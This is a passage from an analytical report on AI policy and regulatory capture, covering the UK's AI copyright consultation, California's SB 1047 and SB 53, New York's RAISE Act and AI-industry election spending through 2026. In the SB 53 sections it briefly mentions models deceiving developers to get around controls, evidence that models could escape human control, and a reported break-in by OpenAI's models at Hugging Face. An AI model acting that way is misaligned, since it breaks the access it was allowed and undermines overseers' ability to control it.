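There is a good case that the consultation led the government to drop a policy that favoured developers. The government published its preferred option, which 3% of respondents supported, and then withdrew it for reasons that closely matched the objections. One reason was that small creators would struggle to opt out, a point that the Creators' Rights Alliance had made and that also appeared in a widely used template. Ministers had presented the opt-out as a compromise, but the replies showed them that the creative industries rejected it and that several leading developers thought it would achieve little.

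But the creative industries had already defeated one exception by lobbying, and might have defeated this one without the 11,520 replies to the consultation. The opponents included Sony Music Entertainment, the Motion Picture Association, which represents film and television producers, and the News Media Association, whose members could argue their case on their newspapers' front pages. These organisations can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and their interests differ from those of the artists they cite in their arguments. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that few licensing deals had benefited individual creators and that any payments would be very small.

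The second account better explains how the plan failed. As in Becker's model, two lobbies competed, and the newer one could not overcome an industry with a great deal to lose. This doesn't show that the creative industries captured the policy, because they kept rights that the law already gave them and failed to get new ones. Nor was the opt-out capture by developers, since it never became law. Whether the public gained is a separate question, which the UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* could not settle. It described the existing law's effect on the economy as uncertain and said the law might be limiting growth.

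### Who was missing

Small AI firms were represented mainly by associations. The Startup Coalition, which speaks for young British technology companies, argued that every option except the broad exception would widen the gap between start-ups and the "tech giants". OpenAI can train a model in California and sell it in London, but a small British company that adapts such a model to read medical scans probably has to copy its data in the UK, under UK law. So the start-ups were on the same side as OpenAI and Anthropic in the consultation, even though leaving the law unchanged may protect those two companies from competition from start-ups.

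Researchers sent few replies, but some of their requests were precise. The BioIndustry Association, three-quarters of whose members are small or medium-sized firms, wanted the right to analyse material that a company had lawfully acquired. Two legal academics, Emily Hudson and James Parish, suggested reforms that would help advance knowledge without encouraging "look-alike essays". A few detailed replies like these produced a new option, an exception focused on research or another specific use. It became the most popular alternative to the original four options, and the government is still considering it. Such an exception might let a laboratory mine scientific papers without letting a company train a model to write songs.

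The largest absent group was people who use AI at work or at home. The UK Government conceded that the replies might not reflect all the sectors that use AI. Ministers held roundtables with the creative, media and AI sectors and with academics, and more than 50 experts joined working groups, but the published descriptions of both mention no consumer organisations. Users had a lot at stake, because if UK copyright rules applied to models trained abroad, developers might delay releasing those models in the UK or keep them out of the country. Officials raised this risk when they declined to extend the rules to such models.

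### Creators as a counterweight

The creators come closer to meeting the conditions for a useful outside voice than most groups in the earlier cases. They want the opposite of what developers want on training data, because they earn money from licences that developers have to pay for. They are divided on other matters. Performers want new rights over digital replicas, which are AI-made copies of a person's face or voice, while film and television producers oppose new legislation.

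Creators also have information of their own, particularly about the market for licences. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed work to AI companies or were in talks to do so, which is useful evidence that licensing can work for small firms. But creators don't know which works a developer has copied. The European Writers' Council ran into the same problem when it asked for a list of titles during the drafting of the EU's code of practice.

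Rights holders get most of their money from audiences and advertisers, so AI developers have had little influence over them. That may change as licensing grows, and a large publisher with an exclusive deal may stop caring whether smaller rivals get deals too.

The duty to report gave creators a public answer to their main arguments, though ministers did not have to answer every objection or change the law. The duty ended when ministers published the report, and creators have found it much harder to get answers since.

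### Where the policy stands in December 2026

UK copyright law on AI training has not changed. In March the government promised a consultation on digital replicas, a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, and a review of the tools creators can use to control their work online. The government then changed, and in July Kanishka Narayan became the first Cabinet-level AI minister. The announcement did not mention intellectual property, according to World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. Koopman's (2026) *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row* reports that publishers urged ministers that month to make AI companies pay for licences, after Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

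On 27 August the government replied to a petition, Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, which had gathered more than 10,000 signatures for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government was still considering whether such a duty would work, and repeated that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the change would support creators, AI companies and the wider economy. In October Dinenage wrote to another minister that it was unclear which department was in charge, and asked when the consultation on digital replicas, which the government had planned for the summer, would begin (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). On 30 November Judi Dench, Ian McKellen and other actors called for a right to object to such replicas. Their union, Equity, said more than 5,000 members had signed the letter (Inquisitr, *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica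 rights*, 2026).

The creators may have to oppose a copyright exception again. The UK abandoned one exception in early 2023 and proposed another less than two years later. According to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026), Australia ruled out an exception in October 2025, but a year later a leaked plan showed that its government was considering an opt-out.

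## California: a vetoed bill, an independent expert group and a second law

AI developers in Britain faced creative industries that were at least as well organised. In California in 2024, most large developers opposed SB 1047, a bill meant to bind them. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He then asked academics for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a weaker law, SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, so we can compare one passed before the independent experts reported with one passed afterwards.

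### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write, publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, which the bill defined as mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would also have had to be able to switch off any model they directly controlled, and that the attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Companies selling large amounts of computing power would have had to check who their customers were. In early versions, a new state office called the Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, according to an analysis by the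 California Senate Judiciary Committee.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned for the bill and issued a joint statement on its defeat, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk also supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. Some Democrats in Congress also objected, telling the Assembly's speaker that the bill still had substantial problems even after late amendments (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

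Fifteen months after asking Congress for a licensing agency, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would not have required a licence. It said that such rules belonged at the federal level. A company that wanted regulation mainly to keep out competitors should have seen some advantage in a state law that imposed high fixed costs.

### Anthropic's letters

Anthropic at first tried to change the bill rather than kill it, offering support in a letter of 23 July 2024 in return for a long list of amendments (Anthropic, 2024). It argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so the state should not dictate what went into a safety plan or sue a company over its plan before any harm had occurred. Under its alternative, companies would publish plans of their own design, and the state would punish those that lied about them. If a catastrophe then happened partly because a plan was poor,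 the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a developer can train a model to refuse, whereas the manufacturer of a terrorist's laptop could not have prevented the attack.

A month later, in a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own version.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill in late August |
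|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some powers moved to another agency |
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Let the quality of a safety plan affect liability | Adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No change |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower protections | No change |
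| Drop the checks on cloud customers | No change |

The evidence of influence is unusually good here because it includes a dated request, a changed text and an admission from the bill's author, Wiener. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes him as saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments". This is not evidence of capture, since the bill never became law. Anthropic had also asked for a liability rule that would have applied to itself. After the amendments, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain.

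Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his work on the bill in a post of 7 December 2026, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces in full in Chinese. He wrote that he had concluded in 2024 that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that all of them detested it. (He did not count Anthropic, which had about 500 employees, as large.) For several weeks he spent hours a day rereading the bill, asking other companies about their objections and studying how other industries are regulated. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsors, and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. He then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition and thought he had nearly succeeded, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict.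 After Anthropic published its cautious letter of support, he called Newsom to repeat its position.

The two letters confirm the public part of this story. Amodei is the only source for the private part, and he was answering a critic from the research group LawAI who had said that Anthropic's actions fell short of its public statements. The post also caused an argument about capture. Amodei wrote that he had read public choice theory, the economics of political self-interest, to test the accusation, and had concluded that critics were applying it to AI in a way that made almost no sense. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports that the Republican congressman Thomas Massie replied with a list of six steps to capture. They begin with chief executives drafting the laws that will regulate them and end with harm to consumers, and Massie put AI at about the third step.

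Massie's first step describes what Amodei says he did. Massie's fourth step, in which regulators receive broad discretion, does not fit SB 1047, because Anthropic asked the legislature to abolish the office that would have had that discretion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that some social media users worried instead that Anthropic's strategy might disadvantage open-source competitors.

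### Why small firms sided with large ones

Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter against the bill, and several prominent academics opposed it. Hardly any of the people they spoke for would have had duties under it. A start-up that spent $60 million training its own model would have been exempt, as would almost every university. Under the August amendments, a firm that adapted another developer's covered model would have been responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million on the adaptation.

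Their objections mostly concerned indirect effects. Many start-ups and university laboratories build on open-weight models that they get free from companies such as Meta. If Meta could be held liable for what strangers did with its models, it might stop publishing them. A start-up that would then have to pay $2 million a year (an invented figure) for a closed model has good reason to care about Meta's liability. Wiener had already tried to address this concern by limiting the shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control. Meta would not have had to recall copies that other people had downloaded, but it would still have faced the threat of liability.

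The thresholds could also change. According to a California State Assembly analysis, committee amendments would have let the Frontier Model Division redefine a covered model from 2027. An investor who hopes a small company will become a big one has to consider the rules for big companies anyway, and who can change them. Anthropic shared this concern in July and proposed that the state be allowed only to raise the threshold.

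SB 1047 did not offer small firms the relief from compliance work that the DIGITAL SME Alliance had sought in Brussels. Small firms would not take on the developers' duties if the bill failed, so they had little to gain from its passing, and they might lose access to a free model if it passed. Their opposition was sincere and also very useful to Meta.

### The veto

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed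 with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act alone, rejecting two common arguments against the bill.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi replied that the "safeguards" at issue mostly meant having a policy, publishing it and following it.

Taken at face value, Newsom's first two reasons are arguments for a law that covers more companies, or for one that regulates uses of AI as the EU does. The law he signed a year later does neither. It has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue. He may have decided that a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light. Or his stated reasons may not have been decisive, given the lobbying and the 32 leading AI companies that he said in his message were based in California.

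### Who the experts were

According to *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), Newsom asked three people on the day of the veto to help California develop rules for AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The resulting study, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), has 23 authors, including 14 at Stanford, five at Berkeley and four at Carnegie. Anthropic later called the group "academics and industry experts", but the report lists no author with a company affiliation.

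Several of the experts had ties to industry. Li had argued publicly against SB 1047 in August 2024, and Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's leading opponents, had invested in her start-up, World Labs. Chayes had run research laboratories at Microsoft. Percy Liang, a senior adviser, had co-founded Together AI, which earns money by hosting open-weight models. The 24 named reviewers of the draft included Bengio and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported the bill. Deborah Raji, the audit researcher who had attended Chuck Schumer's first forum, was one of the authors. No labour union or consumer group appears among the authors or reviewers, and the report's scope excluded work and the environment.

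The expert group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments through an online form. It received more than 100, including some from civil society groups and AI developers, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. The final version, published on 17 June, included a chapter on the feedback and the resulting changes, although the group had no legal duty to respond to comments.

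The final version added that evidence had grown since March that AI models could help novices make biological and other weapons, or could escape human control. Much of the new evidence came from developers. OpenAI had reported in April that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The experts could interpret these findings independently, but they relied on the companies to publish them.

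### What the experts recommended

Bommasani and colleagues did not endorse or oppose any bill. Their principle was "trust but verify", and they supported it with the history of tobacco and oil companies, which had kept damaging research from the public. They said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. They also cited an index in which leading developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about how people use their models.

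They therefore wanted developers to publish more about their training data, safety practices, security, pre-release testing and effects on society. CalMatters, reporting on the draft, highlighted a proposal to encourage developers to share risks and vulnerabilities with companies that make their own versions of a model. This would give those companies the information they most lack.

Bommasani and colleagues called third-party risk assessment essential to the "verify" part, because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models and independent assessors have no commercial reason to play down those risks. They also recommended a legal safe harbour for researchers who look for flaws, because many companies' terms of service let the companies ban or sue them.

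They noted that most existing whistleblower laws protect only people who report a breach of the law. An employee who sees a company release a model in violation of its own safety policy may have seen nothing illegal. They suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of good-faith reports. They left open whether to include contractors, which would improve accountability but cost companies more.

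They proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. A government office would collect the reports and pass them to agencies with the relevant expertise. They advised starting with a narrow list of reportable harms, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones, and expanding the list with experience.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025 as a much smaller bill, with protection for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that was also in SB 1047. In July, about three weeks after the expert group published its final report, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. This timing is good evidence that the group influenced the bill, but many of the final provisions also match what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, before the group existed.

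| Provision | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | Experts and industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | Experts: match the threshold to the law's purpose |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish and follow one | Experts: publish safety practices. Anthropic: let companies choose the content |
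| Liability for catastrophes | Depends partly on the quality of the plan | Dropped | Anthropic had wanted it |
| Outside audits | Yearly | Dropped, but companies must describe any use of outside evaluators | Experts: third-party assessment is essential |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped | Not among the experts' main principles |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Experts: require reports. Anthropic: 15 days |
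| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks | Experts: contractors left open. Anthropic: employees only |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Dropped | Anthropic: drop them |
| New regulator | A Board of Frontier Models | None | Anthropic: no new agency for frontier models |

The matches do not show that Wiener copied Anthropic. The EU's AI Act, for instance, also usually sets a limit of fifteen days for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems. But Amodei says in his post that Anthropic had written a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to SB 53, and that Wiener then had to compromise until at least one other large AI company was willing to be neutral.

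SB 53 therefore contains the disclosure part of Anthropic's 2024 proposal but not the liability part. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. A year later it endorsed SB 53, praising the bill for using disclosure instead of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates."

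Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who does not work on safety but notices something alarming may therefore get no protection from SB 53, though California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of illegal conduct.

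### Did the experts break the deadlock?

There is a good case that they did. In 2024 supporters and opponents had argued about whether catastrophic risk was real and whether California should regulate it at all. The experts included people who had disagreed about SB 1047, and they agreed that the risks justified disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reports. Wiener could present his new bill as following their advice, Anthropic cited them in its endorsement, and Newsom would have found it awkward to veto recommendations he had commissioned. Other states followed, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois, which also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Amodei says that passing SB 53 made it possible to push for stronger bills in several states, and that the Illinois law is the strongest in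 the country.

The less flattering explanation is that the experts lent their authority to a law that developers had already made harmless. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 and that the law lost safety and liability provisions. The law also omits parts of the experts' advice, which supports this explanation. California enacted most of their advice on disclosure but much less of their advice on checking what developers disclose. SB 53 does not require audits or give outside researchers a safe harbour.

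Both explanations are partly right. The experts' work helps to explain why California passed a law at all and why that law relied on disclosure. It does not explain why the law went no further, since the experts had called independent assessment essential. Amodei's account explains that limit, which was set by what one more large developer would accept. The experts could not enforce their advice, and they had finished their work by the time legislators settled the final text.

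If audits and liability would have served the public, their absence from SB 53 is a plausible case of weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the law is still better than none. But the benefit of audits was uncertain. Anthropic thought in 2024 that mandatory audits might be done badly and distract from the core safety aspects of the bill, and few organisations could have carried them out. The stricter bill, SB 1047, had also already been vetoed. SB 53 was a victory for the large developers compared with SB 1047, but a defeat for those that had wanted no state law, since California had none after the veto.

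### The first year of SB 53

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and it is hard to tell from compliance so far whether it makes AI safer. A published safety plan is weak evidence that the law changed anything, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had such plans in 2024, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish theirs. SB 53 adds a penalty for breaking or misrepresenting the plan, but the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish one.

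Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The office's first anonymised summary and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027.

Some serious events may never appear in those summaries. Under SB 53, a developer has to report losing control of a model if this injures or kills somebody. It also has to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is doubtful whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The experts had advised widening the definition of a reportable incident as reports came in, but a near miss that nobody has to report gives officials no reason to widen it.

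## Lobbying and election money in the dispute over state AI laws

SB 53 would lose its force if Congress passed the kind of preemption law that OpenAI and Google had asked for. AI companies have since spent much more on lobbying. According to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Not all of this money went to lobbying for preemption, since Nvidia also lobbies on chip exports and Anthropic has opposed a freeze on state laws without adequate federal safeguards.

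### What lobbying reports leave out

The three-company total excludes some of the biggest spenders. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, roughly the same as in earlier years, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Much of the growth therefore comes from companies that are newer to lobbying in Washington.

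The totals also differ between sources. In *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, Stan (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. That would put the three companies' total at no more than about $5.1 million, but POGO's figures imply about $6.1 million. POGO may have included fees to outside lobbying firms that Stan left out.

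US law requires companies to report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying, which bills and subjects they lobbied on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to reveal which officials they met, how much they spent on each subject, or what they asked for, so a report that lists a preemption bill doesn't show whether the company supported it. The reports also omit lobbying in state capitals, grants to think tanks and advertising aimed at voters.

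### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Congress had no general AI law to replace them. Senate rules let a budget bill pass with a simple majority only if its clauses concern federal money. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate commerce committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on broadband funding, so states that regulated AI would lose access to some of the money.

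Forty state attorneys general from both parties, more than 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress to oppose the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Child-safety groups and unions also opposed it, as did musicians, who wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI copies of their voices. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in The New York Times that the ban was too blunt.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. She withdrew her support a day later and moved to delete the clause, which the Senate did on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for deletion, and supporters of the ban had little to gain from defending it once the compromise had collapsed.

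Even so, the coalition met most of the conditions for a useful outside voice. Governors and attorneys general stood to lose power under preemption, so their interests conflicted directly with those of the companies that wanted it. They had their own staff and budgets, and senators could not easily ignore them. The coalition's members wanted different things from AI regulation, but they only had to agree that Congress should not override the laws states had already passed. Agreeing on a federal law would have been much harder.

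Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn, but dropped the idea in early December. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that pursued the same goal. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their remaining broadband money. He also asked two federal regulators to consider national standards that might override state rules, and asked his advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft was supposed to leave state child-safety laws alone.

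One public-interest argument for a single national law is that a small firm selling in 50 states will find 50 sets of rules harder to follow than Google will. This argument is weak against SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act because their main duties apply only to large companies.

### How New York's law changed

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it the following year.

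| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of such harm | No ban |
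| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New regulator | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The most important changes favoured developers, especially the removal of the ban on releasing dangerous models. But the new office and the lower threshold for harm made the law stricter, and New York kept its 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, while California allowed 15 days. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, an election group funded by AI investors and executives, had opposed the original bill but accepted the amended one.

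Hochul presented the law as building on California's, and a common standard among states would be a good reason for most of the changes. However, if Amodei is right about how California settled its text, a state that copied it would also copy the limits a large developer set, even if no company lobbied the governor. Hochul and the sponsors negotiated in private, so it is hard to tell which changes came from companies and which from a wish to match California.

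### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said the network was a direct response to Anthropic's involvement in AI legislation. A rival network, Public First, followed within months.

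| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic (to a related non-profit); Amodei ($1 million) |
| Position on regulation | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones |
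| Spending on Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The donation figures for Andreessen and Horowitz come from election filings that Fortune reviewed. The spending figures come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the non-profit connected to Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the non-profit millions on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Money given on that condition can still increase election spending, because the recipient can then spend more of its other income on campaigns. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs Public First, denied that it was a tool of Anthropic. He told Brown and colleagues that it had raised $30 million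 from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything.

Election filings have gaps too. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### The Bores primary

Bores entered the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan in October 2025. Opponents argued in an early advertisement that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story. Leading the Future also claimed that it was Bores who had been bought, because Anthropic and its investors were funding support for him. Bores replied that billionaires feared him because he had passed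 the country's strongest AI safety law. A rival candidate, Jack Schlossberg, called the contest a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores by February, when Public First's Democratic arm entered the race with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Public First and its allies soon outspent Leading the Future. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, spent another $3.3 million supporting Bores through his own super PAC. Estimates of total spending by AI groups range from $27 million to nearly $30 million, partly because they count different donors. Gizmodo reported that outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million.

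On 23 June Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, 5,000 votes behind, according to The Information. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, and no AI company had spent heavily for or against him. In his victory speech he told both companies that he would not take his cues from either of them. Carson had said "We win either way" before the vote and described Lasher as very good on AI.

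If Leading the Future wanted to keep supporters of the RAISE Act out of Congress, it failed. It may have succeeded in punishing the act's sponsor, Bores, if that was its aim, but Lasher was already expected to win and had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. NPR judged that the heavy advertising had mainly made Bores better known. The attacks may have helped him, and the spending in his defense may have hurt him, but one election with millions spent on each side isn't enough to separate the two effects.

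### What the November elections showed

AI super PACs became more cautious after the New York primary. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. But by late October, when Sledge published his analysis, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

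Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million, the most it spent on any competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". According to Stan, most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. By then, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

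The results are good evidence that the money could not reliably decide elections, but they don't show that it had no effect. Democrats won control of Congress in a campaign that opposition to data centres helped to shape (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Many Republicans would have lost that year regardless of who paid for their advertising. The money may have narrowed some of their losses and widened others because voters disliked its source.

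A group's wins should also be treated with caution, because a super PAC that spreads money across safe seats can advertise a high success rate without changing any results. Sledge describes the AI networks as following the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only ten of 18 competitive races.

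### Whether rival companies check each other

In the Bores primary, the side that wanted stricter rules spent about twice as much as its opponents. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards and told POGO that all of the money was on the side of no regulation. Becker's model predicts contests like this primary when a policy divides an industry. The rivalry also gave Bores a defence that most state legislators could not have paid for.

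But a company will pay to defend only the rules it can accept. Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047 in its early form, and both networks could accept the amended RAISE Act. A legislator who proposed a stricter law, with strong liability or a ban on dangerous releases, might face attacks from Leading the Future without help from Anthropic's allies. This could push legislators towards laws that at least one large developer already supports. Anthropic may be right about what the public needs, but voters would still be choosing between positions with wealthy sponsors.

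Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and non-profits before the midterms. It argues that spending on this scale drowns out ordinary citizens. On this view, the donors' disagreements with one another matter little, because the donors still decide which questions candidates have to answer.

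The two donor networks mainly fought over safety rules and state powers, but many voters cared more about how data centres would affect their area, an issue the donors had not chosen. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November. Lasher also won on a platform of AI regulation without depending on either company, though he depended partly on a different billionaire. The rivalry between AI companies therefore checked preemption and attacks on state safety laws, where their interests conflicted. It offered much less protection on questions where both companies wanted the same thing or neither had much at stake.

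### Why losing money can still deter

A super PAC can influence legislation even when it loses a race. Kovacevich described much of the spending as a signal to other politicians that those who push for AI rules without the industry's input will become targets. Before the vote, White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the winning side could use the result to threaten other candidates.

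Threatening to spend against a candidate is easier than raising the money to respond, because an individual could give a House candidate at most $3,500 per election in 2026. Bores would have needed more than 2,300 people to give the maximum to match the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against him. A state legislator who watched the race might decide to leave AI legislation to others, or to drop the clause that companies dislike most. Public First's support for Bores weakened the threat, but only for legislators who expected the same support.

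Politicians' fear of a super PAC also depends on its reputation. In May, Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) treated AI money as a danger to politicians, but by November AI groups had lost their most expensive contests. White argues that crypto super PACs have lost much of the dominance that made members of Congress fear them, and the same is probably true of AI super PACs. When he conceded, Bores said his opponents had wanted to make people afraid but had instead learned that people were ready to push back.

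Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write. The public record doesn't suggest a general retreat from AI legislation. Federal lawmakers had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI by October 2026, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that states continued to act on AI that month, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Those senators may have feared a super PAC, agreed with the companies, or opposed the bills for other reasons. To show deterrence, a researcher would need to find legislators who weakened or abandoned a proposal after the attacks on Bores, and show that they hadn't already planned to.

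## The 2026 White House accord and the company-written federal bill

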